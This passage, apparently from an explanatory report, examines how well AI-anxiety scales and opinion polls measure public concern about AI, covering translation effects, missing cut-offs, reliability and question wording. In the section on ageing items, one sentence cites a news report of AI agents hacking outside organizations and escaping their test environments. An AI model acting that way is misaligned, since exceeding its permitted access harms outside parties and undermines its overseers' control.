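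Cai and colleagues suggest that people in China tend to think holistically and so see the functions as one thing, while Westerners analyze them separately. They also suggest that AI was still too new in China for people to distinguish its functions. The first explanation can't apply to fears about AI in general, because *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* found the four AIAS factors among Chinese music students, though the fit was modest. But fear of a robot and fear of losing a job are easier to tell apart than the threats from software that predicts loan defaults and software that recognizes them.

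The way Cai and colleagues ran the survey could also have produced a single factor. German respondents answered 12 items on one topic. Chinese respondents answered all 36 items, plus 40 questions about their emotions and anxiety, for 1.7 yuan (about US$0.25). Two of the lending items differ only in whether the software "detects" or "records" the probability of a default. Someone facing dozens of such items may stop looking for the differences and give them all the same answer. To find out whether culture matters, researchers would have to give the same number of items to people in both countries and analyze the answers together.

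### Fear of AI in 20 countries

The largest comparison of fear of AI across countries used single questions instead of a scale. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people, 500 in each country, in samples representative by age and gender. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States (above 64) and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China (below 53).

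To make the answers comparable, Dong and colleagues had the survey translated and then translated back, and gave a short definition of each occupation. Participants also watched a one-minute video about AI, with subtitles in their own language, and had to answer two questions about it correctly. The video was useful because people in one country might otherwise have pictured a robot while people in another pictured a chatbot.

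None of these steps shows that 60 points means the same amount of fear in India as in Japan. The article itself doesn't report a test of measurement invariance, and such a test wasn't possible for a single occupation, such as judges, because each had only one question. To check whether the differences between countries could be due to chance, the researchers created 20 artificial countries by drawing answers at random from the whole sample. The variance between these countries was 1.0 to 4.2, depending on the occupation, compared with 13.2 to 37.1 between the real ones. Chance therefore doesn't explain the differences, but they could still come from differences in how people use a 100-point scale.

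Dong and colleagues suggest that researchers concerned about this problem can convert the ratings into ranks. If people in one country rate every occupation ten points higher, the order of the occupations stays the same. The study's most secure findings are about this order. AI judges were the most feared or second most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17. However, ranks can't show which country is the most afraid, because they remove each country's overall level of fear along with its answering habits.

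In 17 of the 20 countries, people were less afraid of AI in occupations where they thought it could display more of the necessary traits, such as fairness or warmth. The exceptions were China, Japan and Turkey, the three countries with the lowest fear. Dong and colleagues decline to interpret these exceptions, since so few could be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that people in those countries used the fear scale differently.

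The study gives little support to the idea that East Asian cultures in general are more afraid of AI. Dong and colleagues also cite a finding by Neudert, Knuutila and Howard that 47 percent of North Americans and 11 percent of East Asians were worried about harmful AI. Hajek and colleagues' explanation for the high Taiwanese scores depends on Taiwan's own technology industry, so neither result refutes it. But together the results are a reason to look for other evidence before concluding that people in Taiwan are more anxious than people in Germany.

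### Testing the comparison

Alignment is one of several methods that make comparisons between countries safer. Statisticians developed it because perfect scalar invariance is rare when a study covers many countries. It first lets every loading and intercept vary between countries, then searches for the country averages that leave most items nearly equal and a few clearly different. If Americans answered one item unusually and the rest as expected, alignment would largely confine the problem to that item. But it relies on most items being comparable, so it couldn't correct for a word like *Angst* that affects nearly all of them.

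Anchoring vignettes can reveal whether one group gives higher ratings than another for the same level of anxiety. Respondents rate the anxiety of an invented person before rating their own. For example, they might read that Anna puts off opening a new AI program at work for days and sleeps badly the night before she has to use it. Suppose a typical German gives Anna a 4 and himself a 3, and a typical Taiwanese respondent gives Anna a 5 and herself a 4. Their self-ratings differ by one point, but both consider themselves one point less anxious than Anna, so the difference probably comes from how they use the scale.

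This method works only if people in both countries see the same amount of anxiety in Anna and judge themselves by the standard they apply to her. If people in one country thought she was lazy rather than anxious, the comparison would be misleading. Researchers would also need several such characters, including some who are anxious about misuse or lost jobs.

Interviews can show why an item works differently across countries or languages. An interviewer might ask Germans to explain in their own words what it would mean to have *Angst* about reading a manual, and then ask whether they would use another word for a milder feeling. Talik and colleagues recommend similar research in each country on what people think it means for AI to be positive for humanity. For example, a Polish respondent might think of medicine and an American of economic growth.

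An experiment could then measure how much the wording matters. Researchers could randomly give half of a German sample the current items and the other half a version with a milder phrase, such as *macht mich nervös* ("makes me nervous"), in the learning items and *ich mache mir Sorgen* ("I worry") in the others. Because chance decides who gets which version, a clear difference in the averages would have to come from the words. With 400 people, the standard error of the difference would be:

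32.6 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = about 3.3 points

A shift of half a point per item, or 10.5 points in total, would be more than three times as large, so even this small survey would probably detect it. The result would not show which German version is closest to what the Taiwanese respondents read. For that, researchers would need the original questionnaire and people fluent in both languages to answer both versions a few weeks apart.

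## Can scores show how many people are anxious, or a rise over time?

A norm shows how a score compares with other people's scores. A cut-off is a score above which a person is considered, for example, to need treatment. The AIAS has norms, such as the German percentiles (22 at the 10th, 70 at the median and 112 at the 90th), but Hajek and colleagues point out that it has no cut-off for problematic anxiety. The bookkeeper who scored 84 would rank above about two-thirds of German adults, but her rank doesn't show whether her anxiety is a problem.

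Her rank also depends on the comparison group. A score of 75 is average for retired Germans but nine points above the average for those who work full-time. The norms apply only to the version with seven answer options. In *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, nursing students chose from five options, which made the maximum total 105, so even a student who strongly agreed with every item would score below the German 90th percentile.

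### Percentages without a cut-off

This scale has no cut-off, so it gives no basis for claiming that some percentage of people "suffer from AI anxiety". Anyone who makes that claim has to choose the score above which people count as anxious. The table gives estimates of how many Germans would count as anxious under three possible choices. The estimates assume that scores follow a normal curve, which fits the median and the 90th percentile well.

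| Average answer required | Total score | Estimated share of Germans at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 out of 7 | 84 | 33 percent |
| 5 out of 7 | 105 | 14 percent |
| 6 out of 7 | 126 | 4 percent |

A journalist could use the same data to report that one German in three is anxious about AI, or one in 25, depending on the cutoff score. Setting the cutoff at a percentile doesn't solve this. If the top 10 percent of scorers in a country count as anxious, the result is always 10 percent, however anxious people there are.

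Labels such as "moderate" have the same weakness. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* reports a pooled average of 59.26 and calls it moderate anxiety, although it is about ten points below the average for German adults. The pooled figure is also hard to interpret because the meta-analysis accepted two versions of the scale. In two of the studies it reviewed, Turkish family physicians averaged 76.30 on the 21-item version and Turkish nurses averaged 43.36 on the 16-item version. If the nurses had the five answer options that Derin describes for the shorter version, we can calculate how far each average lies between the lowest and highest possible totals:

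(76.30 − 21) / (147 − 21) = 0.44 and (43.36 − 16) / (80 − 16) = 0.43

The two groups were about equally anxious by this measure, even though their average scores differ by 33 points. A score of 59.26 would be fairly low on the long version (0.30) and fairly high on the short one (0.68).

To set a cut-off, researchers would first have to decide what it should identify, such as worry about AI that disrupts a person's sleep or work. Clinicians would then interview several hundred people without seeing their scores. The researchers would look for the score that best separates people with the problem from those without it, and check it on a new sample. The GAD-7, the questionnaire on anxiety symptoms, has cut-offs because its developers compared scores with clinicians' diagnoses.

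Even with a good cut-off, the share of people above it would not equal the share with the problem. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 adults lose sleep over AI. A cut-off that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly catches 15 percent of the other 950 would select 40 people with the problem and about 143 without it. A newspaper might then report that 18 percent of adults lose sleep over AI, when the true figure is 5 percent. Researchers who know both error rates from the interviews can work backward to the true share:

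(0.1825 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.05

No one has published error rates of this kind for the AIAS.

### The precision of a score and of an average

For one person's total on the German scale, the typical random error is:

32.6 × √(1 − 0.97) = about 5.6 points

The 95 percent margin is roughly twice as large, or 11 points either way. The bookkeeper's score of 84 could therefore reflect a true level from 73 to 95, or roughly the 54th to the 78th percentile. With a cut-off of 90, her score wouldn't reliably show whether her true level was above or below it.

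An average is much more precise than one person's score, because chance differences between individuals largely cancel out. With 3,270 people, the standard error is 32.6 / √3,270 = 0.57, so the margin of error around the German average of 69.6 is about 1.1 points.

That margin covers only the effect of chance on who took part. The survey company invited 28,886 people, and about 11 percent completed the questionnaire. Hajek and colleagues suspect that online panels include too few people who fear new technology, and that the true average is higher. If the people who didn't complete the survey were five points more anxious than those who did, the average for everyone invited would be about 4.4 points higher than the respondents' average, four times the margin.

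A precise average can also describe very different populations. A country where everyone scored about 70 would have nearly the same average as one where half the people were completely unworried and scored 21, and the other half scored 118.

### Answering the same questions twice

The 11-point margin is probably too small, because alpha treats only inconsistency between items as error. If the bookkeeper has a bad week and marks every item a little higher, alpha counts the increase as real anxiety. A retest two weeks later would count it as error if her answers had returned to normal.

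No one appears to have published a retest study of the AIAS. If its retest reliability were 0.80, which is only a guess, the margin of error for one person's score would grow from 11 to 29 points. That score would then have to change by about 40 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Retesting a scale takes little work. In *Development of the nursing artificial intelligence readiness scale for nursing students*, 45 participants answered the questionnaire again after two weeks. Their average score went from 72.3 to 71.8, and the intraclass correlation was 0.952. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this version of the statistic also falls if everyone's score shifts by the same amount. With so few people, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.91 and 0.97. Readiness to use AI may also be steadier than anxiety about it, and some students may have remembered their earlier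 answers.

Dodouh reports repeat reliability for a new AI anxiety scale for adults in Aleppo, but this isn't evidence for the AIAS, which has different items. The "stability" reported for *The AI Stress and Anxiety Scale (AISAS)* isn't evidence for it either, because it means that the same factors appeared in two different samples.

A longer interval makes it less likely that people remember their answers but more likely that their anxiety really changes. With three surveys of the same people, researchers can separate real change from random error. Suppose scores correlate at 0.72 between the first and second surveys, at 0.72 between the second and third, and at 0.64 between the first and third. The reliability is then:

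0.72 × 0.72 / 0.64 = 0.81

The formula works because random error lowers all three correlations by the same proportion, while real change accumulates and so lowers the correlation between the first and third surveys the most. It assumes that the scale is equally reliable each time and that change happens step by step.

### Following the same people

Polls suggest that unease about AI has grown. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2026, up from 37 percent in 2021. There is no comparable series for the AIAS.

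Several recent panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, include questions about AI but don't measure anxiety over time. In *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026) studied positive and negative attitudes using three waves of a survey of 8,806 people in six European countries. *Beyond Overlap* describes a two-wave study in China that measured how strongly people identified with AI and, 15 days later, how threatened they felt by it. The researchers measured threat only once, so the study can't show whether feelings of threat rose.

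Oksanen and colleagues tested a scale over time in Finland. In August and September 2024, 2,109 workers answered the five items on confidence in learning to use AI, and 1,680 answered them again between February and April 2025. The researchers tested the same levels of invariance as in comparisons between countries, but compared the two surveys instead. A person who misreads an item once may well misread it again, so a model of this kind normally allows each item's errors to correlate across the two surveys.

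The CFI stayed at 0.994 as Oksanen and colleagues made the loadings, intercepts and amount of random error equal across the two surveys, and the RMSEA improved slightly, from 0.047 to 0.039. Judging by its degrees of freedom, the model with equal intercepts also held average confidence constant. That made the test stricter than necessary, but the scale still passed. The averages of 23.1 and 22.8, on a range from 5 to 35, are therefore comparable and show that confidence hardly changed. The second survey had a fifth fewer people, so even this small drop could reflect who stayed in the study.

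Scales of general anxiety can pass such tests too. *Dynamic relationships among anxiety, psychological resilience, and academic engagement* reports three surveys of junior secondary school students, in which the CFI for anxiety didn't change when the researchers made the intercepts equal over time. But feeling tense probably meant much the same to these students each time, whereas an AI anxiety scale is about a technology that may have changed considerably between surveys.

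### Items that age

Wang and Wang wrote the AIAS before chatbots came into wide use. None of its items mentions chatbots, and four are about human-like robots, including one about robots taking people's jobs.

People may now think of different situations when they read other items. In 2019, learning to use an AI product might have suggested a technical course. Today it can mean typing a question into a phone, so scores on the learning items could fall even if people were just as nervous about difficult technology. Scores on the item about depending on AI and losing reasoning skills could instead rise, because students who once read it as a prediction may now think of essays they wrote with AI.

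News events can raise scores on the item about AI getting out of control without making people more anxious. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations, which raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape their test environments. A respondent who follows the news may now agree that AI "may get out of control" because she has read that it happened. If she moves from 4 to 6 on this item for that reason, her anxiety score rises by two points even if she feels no more anxious. If nearly everyone came to agree with the item, it would no longer help to distinguish anxious people from calm ones.

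When an item ages in this way, its intercept changes. An invariance test can detect the change if the other items in the subscale still work as before. But if the news raised answers to all four items on misuse and control by similar amounts, the test would not detect it, just as it would not detect a translation effect shared by every item.

Replacing old items would make a scale more relevant, but its new scores would not be comparable with earlier ones. Researchers could include both old and new items in at least one survey and use the answers to link the two sets of scores.

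### A five-point rise

Suppose a German survey in 2028 has as many respondents as the 2025 survey and finds an average of 74.6, five points higher. The margin of error for the difference would be about 1.6 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. People might have become more anxious, formed more accurate beliefs about AI, or come to understand the term "AI" differently. All three could also have happened at once.

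If people had become more anxious, more of them should report tension, lost sleep or avoidance, including people whose opinion of AI's likely effects hadn't changed. Scores would probably also rise on items that have little to do with the news, such as the one about reading a manual. If the rise were spread evenly over the 21 items, each item's score would increase by about 0.24 points.

If people's beliefs had become more accurate, their scores should rise mainly on the items where the evidence had changed. If the whole increase came from the four items on misuse and control, each would rise by 1.25 points and the other 17 would stay the same. People's estimates of how likely these harms are should also rise. But gloomier beliefs would produce the same pattern whether or not they were more accurate. To tell the difference, researchers would need to test calibration, for example by comparing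 people's forecasts with what happens.

A change in what people mean by "AI" could raise the average even if nobody's feelings changed. Hajek and colleagues list it as a limitation that the scale doesn't make clear which technologies it refers to. Suppose people who think of chatbots when they read "AI" average 64, and people who think of agents that act on their own average 84. If the share who think of agents grew from 28 to 53 percent, the average would go from 69.6 to 74.6:

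0.28 × 84 + 0.72 × 64 = 69.6

0.53 × 84 + 0.47 × 64 = 74.6

Researchers can reduce this problem by telling respondents what "AI" refers to. IWM Tübingen's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey*, the last questionnaire in a six-wave study of the same people, opens with a definition of AI as language-based, generative systems. The answers then can't be assumed to cover fears about other kinds of AI, such as military robots. Even with a fixed definition, the systems it describes can become more capable between surveys.

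Naming a specific use of AI also makes answers easier to compare over time. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared answers from before and after the boom about seven uses of AI, including decisions on hiring and on releasing prisoners. Acceptance fell for five of them, and the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23.9 to 30.1 percent. Respondents considered the same decisions both times, although they may have imagined a different kind of AI making them.

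An experiment within the 2028 survey could test more directly whether the meaning of "AI" had changed. Researchers would give a random half of the sample the usual items and ask the other half to answer about one clearly described system, such as a chatbot that can only write text. They would need to have done the same in an earlier survey for comparison. If scores rose only among people who got the usual items, a change in what "AI" brings to mind would be a likely cause. As a further check, researchers could ask everyone afterward which system they had been thinking of.

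## Can policymakers read public concern from these scales?

A minister drafting an AI bill may want to know how many people are concerned about AI, what worries them, how strong the worry is and what they want the government to do. Wang and Wang developed the AIAS to study motivation for learning, so it provides little of this information. Opinion polls provide more, but their results depend heavily on the form of the question.

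| What a policymaker may ask | AIAS scores | Opinion polls |
|---|---|---|
| How many people are concerned? | No answer, because the scale has no cut-off | An answer for the exact question used |
| What concerns them? | A partial answer from the subscales | A good answer if the poll covers each harm separately |
| How strong is the concern? | Only how it compares with other people's | A partial answer if the poll covers daily worry or political priorities |
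| What do they want done? | No answer | An answer that depends on the options offered |

Neither kind of survey shows whether the concern is well founded.

The AIAS subscales leave out some of what worries people most. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2026 topline report, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives Americans' views on how AI will affect 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Views were most negative on privacy and data security, and the AIAS has no item on either. Sixty-nine percent expected a negative effect in that area, compared with only 16 percent for medical research.

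The subscales also combine worries that call for different laws. The AIAS, for example, puts misuse and loss of control in one subscale. A minister choosing between harsher penalties for AI-assisted fraud and safety tests for agents would want separate figures for the two. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so.

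Its job items have a similar gap, because none is about the respondent's own job. In the Annenberg surveys, 58 percent expected AI to be bad for employment, but only 29 percent worried about losing their own job or some of their hours. Another 30 percent were not working, so about 41 percent of those with jobs were worried (29 / 70). The 58 percent figure might support a law on layoffs in general, while the 29 percent figure is more useful for estimating demand for retraining.

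### Concern as an obstacle to adoption

The AIAS is better suited to finding out what keeps people from using AI. Wang and Wang define AI anxiety as something that inhibits use. Hajek and colleagues suggest using the German version to predict people's willingness to use AI products, and add that a better understanding of the anxiety may inspire "awareness campaigns (to encourage acceptance)". For that purpose, it makes sense that the scale has eight items on learning to use AI and none on what the government should do.

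There is a good case for reducing fear that keeps people from a helpful tool. A March 2026 poll asked Americans whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a human, and 14 percent said a human alone (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Suppose that radiologists find five cancers per 1,000 women screened when working alone and six when working with AI. If 14 percent of a million women refused the AI, radiologists would miss 140 cancers that they would have found with it. A short anxiety scale about medical AI might help a hospital identify the women who refused out of fear, so that staff could talk to them.

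Another 81 percent wanted both AI and a human to read the scan. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees this as a lack of trust in AI. The preference may also be sensible, since two readers can catch each other's mistakes. If so, a campaign to talk people out of it could make their care worse.

A government that treats public concern only as an obstacle loses the information in it. Suppose a welfare office uses a program that wrongly flags one honest claimant in 50 as a fraud. Claimants hear about this and become anxious. The office runs a friendly information campaign, and the claimants' average AIAS score falls by five points. The campaign succeeded if its aim was to reduce anxiety, but the program still flags one honest claimant in 50, and fewer of those flagged may now complain.

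The total score could even fall while the relevant worry rises. If a training course lowered claimants' answers by one point on each of the eight learning items, and news of the errors raised them by 1.5 points on each of the four items on misuse and control, the total would fall by two points (−8 + 6 = −2). The office would report slightly less anxiety even though claimants had become much more worried about the program.

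High acceptance of AI isn't in itself a sign of good policy, either. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared 47 countries and found that people in less democratic ones accept AI more. After they controlled for income, education, age and knowledge of AI, a five-point rise on a ten-point democracy index was associated with a drop of only 0.2 to 0.3 points on seven-point measures of acceptance and perceived trustworthiness. This link doesn't show cause and effect, and the answers may not be fully comparable across countries. Still, it is a reason not to make the highest possible acceptance a policy goal.

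Campaigners have the opposite aim. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public to demand regulation, so in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* they tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which had the most potential to mobilize them. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. These results can help campaigners choose messages, but they don't show which harm people think is greatest. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death, so a message about extinction could fail even with someone who believes it.

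### One month, seven answers

In April 2023, several organizations asked Americans about AI and human extinction, or about worry over AI in general. Their results ranged from 4 to 46 percent.

| What respondents answered | Result | Organization |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned they were that AI would end the human race | 46 percent at least somewhat concerned | YouGov |
| How likely AI was to do so, with no time limit | 44 percent at least somewhat likely | YouGov |
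| How much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects | 28 percent a fair amount or more | Rethink Priorities |
| How likely AI was to cause extinction within 50 years | 22 percent at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities |
| Which three events could cause extinction within 100 years, in their own words | 12 percent named AI | Existential Risk Observatory |
| How likely AI was to cause extinction within 10 years | 9 percent at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities |
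| Which cause of extinction was likeliest, from a list | 4 percent chose AI | Rethink Priorities |

Part of the spread comes from the samples. YouGov, a polling company, matched 1,000 members of its online panel to the US population. The research group Rethink Priorities recruited about 2,400 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and adjusted the results to represent US adults. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of existential risks, surveyed about 300 people from Prolific. But Rethink Priorities got 4, 9, 22 and 28 percent from the same people, so differences between the questions must account for much of the spread.

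The wording of the question does not explain YouGov's figure of 46 percent, because two polls that asked it differently produced the same result. The first put the question after one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics thought this might have frightened people. For the second, later that month, YouGov changed the order, added eight other possible causes of extinction and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible.

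It is less clear what those people meant. Rethink Priorities points out that "concerned" could mean that a respondent thinks extinction is probable, thinks it would be terrible or actually feels anxious about it. Its own survey asked how much people worry in daily life about any negative effects of AI, including lost jobs, and only 28 percent worried at least a fair amount. A minister would therefore be badly wrong to infer that nearly half the country worries this much about extinction.

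Naming a danger also makes people more likely to report concern. In the YouGov poll, 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66 percent were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. Anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race should logically also be concerned about its end in general. Surveys of AI researchers have produced a similar inconsistency.

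The open question can instead miss concern about AI. Someone who fills the available spaces with "nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic" may be quite worried about AI too. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, answers such as "robots" and "computers" counted as AI, but "technology" did not. The open question is best for learning what comes to mind unprompted, while a question that names AI better indicates how people would react if a politician raised the subject.

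The fairer comparison for YouGov's 46 percent is the 12 percent who named AI in the Observatory's April 2023 survey, and the difference is very large. People often use the 7 percent from the Observatory's first survey instead, but that survey took place in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, so the comparison mixes the effect of the format with four months of news.

### Newer polls

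Concern about extinction has since risen by some measures, though not steadily. On YouGov's question, it fell to 36 percent in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and YouGov (2025) found that it had increased again since March 2025. In the Observatory's surveys, the share naming AI rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 15 percent in 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in 2026. Each survey had 300 participants, so the first increase could easily be due to chance. The last increase, of ten points, is larger than its margin of error of about seven. The Observatory says the 34 percent isn't very meaningful alone, because some participants didn't take the questions seriously.

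In September 2026, Quinnipiac found 73 percent of Americans concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In another poll that month, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The 27-point difference between YouGov's 46 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 does not measure a rise in concern, because the questions differed. YouGov asked about AI that "will cause" the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially" threaten it, which is much easier to be concerned about.

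Agreement between polls can mislead as well. In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In September, 64 percent said it was developing too fast, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The two results look the same, but the other answers differ:

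| Answer | Pew, February | AP-NORC, September |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63 percent | 64 percent |
| About right | 19 percent | 27 percent |
| Too slow | 2 percent | 8 percent |
| Not sure | 16 percent | Not reported |

Pew let people say they were not sure. Without that option, most unsure people may choose "about right" or "too slow". Those two answers together were 14 points higher in the September poll. If so, offering the option has little effect on the share saying "too fast", but a minister who relied on the September poll alone would overestimate how many people are content with the pace. Opinions may also have changed in the seven months between the polls.

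Even the age group that appears most concerned differs between polls. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 59 percent of people aged 65 and over felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, the highest share of any age group. In the Annenberg survey, which began the same month, people that age were the least likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, at 30 percent, compared with 47 percent of adults under 30. Perhaps many older people dislike encountering AI at the bank but expect it to do the country some good. A government planning a campaign for the most worried people would choose a different audience depending on which poll it used.

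A belief can also be common without affecting how people vote. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25 percent held the belief but didn't rank AI as a top issue, only about 2 percent did both. If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect 0.27 × 0.06 = 1.6 percent. The published figures are too rounded for an exact comparison, but voters who expected extinction seem hardly more likely than others to make AI a priority.

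### Does concern predict what people want done?

Anyone who uses anxiety scores to guide regulation assumes that anxious people want different laws from calm people. The original and German validation studies of the AIAS didn't test this, so they can't show whether a high scorer wants a pause in AI development or just simpler instructions for using AI.

Rethink Priorities tested whether worry about AI is linked to support for AI policies, although it measured worry with a single question rather than a validated anxiety scale. People were more likely to support a pause on some AI research if they worried more, expected more harm or thought extinction within 50 years was more likely. However, worry and expected extinction were not robustly linked to support for regulation of AI by a federal agency.

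The Annenberg survey suggests that the link between pessimism and support for regulation is loose:

| Group | Expect a negative impact on the US | Say the government has done too little to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Did not use AI in the past month | 54 percent | 71 percent |
| Light users | 40 percent | 70 percent |
| Heavy users | 29 percent | 63 percent |
| Democrats | 41 percent | 80 percent |
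| Republicans | 36 percent | 58 percent |

Non-users were 25 points more pessimistic than heavy users but only 8 points more likely to want more regulation. Democrats and Republicans were about equally pessimistic (the 5-point gap could be chance) but differed by 22 points on regulation. Views on regulation probably depend a good deal on what people think of government. An anxiety scale doesn't measure that, so two voters with the same score could want opposite laws. But these figures compare groups, and the link between pessimism and support for regulation could be stronger among individuals within each group.

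Many people who are unconcerned about AI also want rules for it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 25 percent were not concerned about a threat to human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Only 14 percent opposed the standards or had no opinion. Even if all of them were unconcerned, another 11 percent of Americans were unconcerned and supported the standards. At least 44 percent of the unconcerned (11 / 25) therefore supported them.

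Policy views can change while general concern stays the same. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent between early spring and summer 2026. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 to 39 percent over the same period, a change small enough to be due to chance. Policymakers who tracked only general attitudes would have missed the rise in opposition to data centers, which was one of the larger recent changes in opinion about AI.

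A policy question has format effects of its own. In 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three wordings of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57 percent with no arguments, 61 percent with the supporters' argument and 60 percent with arguments from both sides. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to matter little. But with about 333 people per wording, the margin of error for a difference is roughly:

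1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 333 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 333) = about 7.5 points

The test could therefore have missed an effect of five points. The results do make an effect of 20 points very unlikely.

Changing the number of options appears to matter far more. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. When Quinnipiac offered four possible speeds for AI development in 2026, only 30 percent chose to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who accept a pause when it is the only measure offered seem to prefer a milder one when they can choose it. The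 Future of Life Institute and Quinnipiac surveys also differed in wording and date, but a general rise in concern since 2025 would have increased the share choosing to stop in Quinnipiac's survey.

Both figures are accurate, but the first suggests how many people would tolerate a pause and the second how many would choose one. Campaigners have an obvious reason to quote the first. Otto is more cautious than most, writing for the Existential Risk Observatory in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that majority support for regulation aimed specifically at preventing extinction was still unlikely.

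Some policy details are too unfamiliar to the public for a poll to settle. When the Annenberg researchers asked whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI, a third of Americans were not sure. Without that option, many of them would probably have picked a side, and policymakers might have mistaken their guesses for public support.

### Who answers

Even with a perfect scale, researchers can't measure public concern if they survey mainly students and nurses. Hajek and colleagues note that most earlier AIAS studies used small, selective samples, mainly from Turkey. Such samples are fine for studying how anxiety relates to learning in a nursing school, but they include few retirees or people in other occupations.

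Large samples sometimes exclude people too. Mukherjee and colleagues left out rural residents when they developed their Indian scale, although most Indians live in rural areas. The German study covers ages 18 to 74 and matches the population by age, sex and state, but all participants already belonged to an online panel.

Online surveys tend to miss people who avoid technology, but pollsters have ways to reach more of them. AP-NORC and Annenberg use panels whose members were chosen at random, so people can't sign themselves up. Pew Research Center (2026) used to give tablets and data plans to panel members without home internet, and now offers a telephone version of its questionnaire.

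The Annenberg figures give a rough idea of how much non-users matter. About 21 percent of adults had not used AI in the past month, 45 percent were light users and 34 percent were heavy users. If a survey missed all the non-users, the share expecting a negative impact would be:

(0.45 × 40 + 0.34 × 29) / 0.79 = about 35 percent

The real figure was 39 percent, so the survey would be about four points too low, which is a noticeable but not disastrous error. The error may be larger than that, because the Annenberg panel is itself online and probably misses some of the people who avoid technology most.

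A survey that leaves out people who don't use AI can also overestimate concern about extinction. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63 percent of frequent AI users were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used it. Researchers therefore can't correct for missing people by assuming that the true level of concern is always higher than measured.

### Matching the question to the decision

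The AIAS is most useful to policymakers for decisions about teaching people to use AI. A city that wants to help older residents use an AI-based benefits service could give them the learning subscale before and after a course, then check whether they use the service. It wouldn't need the other 13 items. It should also interview a few people who scored high to find out what worries them.

Questions about a specific system, such as software that reads scans, are better than any general scale for making decisions about that system. For a decision about a law, the government needs to poll a representative sample, using questions that describe the law, mention its likely cost and offer a realistic alternative. A general anxiety score can't replace either of these, however high its alpha.

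An official who does receive an average AIAS score should ask for several other figures before using it:

- the average for each subscale, and the share of people who chose each answer to the items that matter for the decision
- the version, language and number of answer options
- the dates of the survey, the way researchers recruited people and the share of those invited who took part
- the margin of error, and the share who gave the same answer to every item

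Separate questions on likelihood, severity, worry and policy are worth the extra time when each answer would lead to a different action. Suppose an energy ministry wants to know what people think about AI systems that help run the power grid. It could ask:

1. How likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that a fault in such a system will cause a blackout of more than a day in the next five years?
2. If that happened, how much harm would it do to your household?
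3. In the past month, how often have you worried about it?
4. Should the government require a human operator to approve the system's decisions, even if this raised electricity bills by 2 percent?

A man who depends on a home dialysis machine might answer 3 percent, "very great harm", "every day" and "yes". His estimate is low and his worry is understandable, so he needs a backup power supply more than a leaflet about how rare blackouts are. His neighbor might answer 60 percent, "little harm", "never" and "no". If engineers put the chance at 1 percent, the leaflet could correct her estimate, but she has no worry to relieve. A single question about concern could record both of them as "somewhat concerned".

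A ministry that only wants to know whether opinion is changing can use one question instead of four if it repeats the question every year, as Pew does, and never changes the wording or the answer options.

When a poll may influence a law, the ministry should have the pollster write two fair versions of the policy question and assign them to respondents at random. With 1,000 people per version, a difference of more than about 4.4 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. If support for a pause were 64 percent with one version and 30 percent with the other, the ministry would need to publish both figures and both questions.
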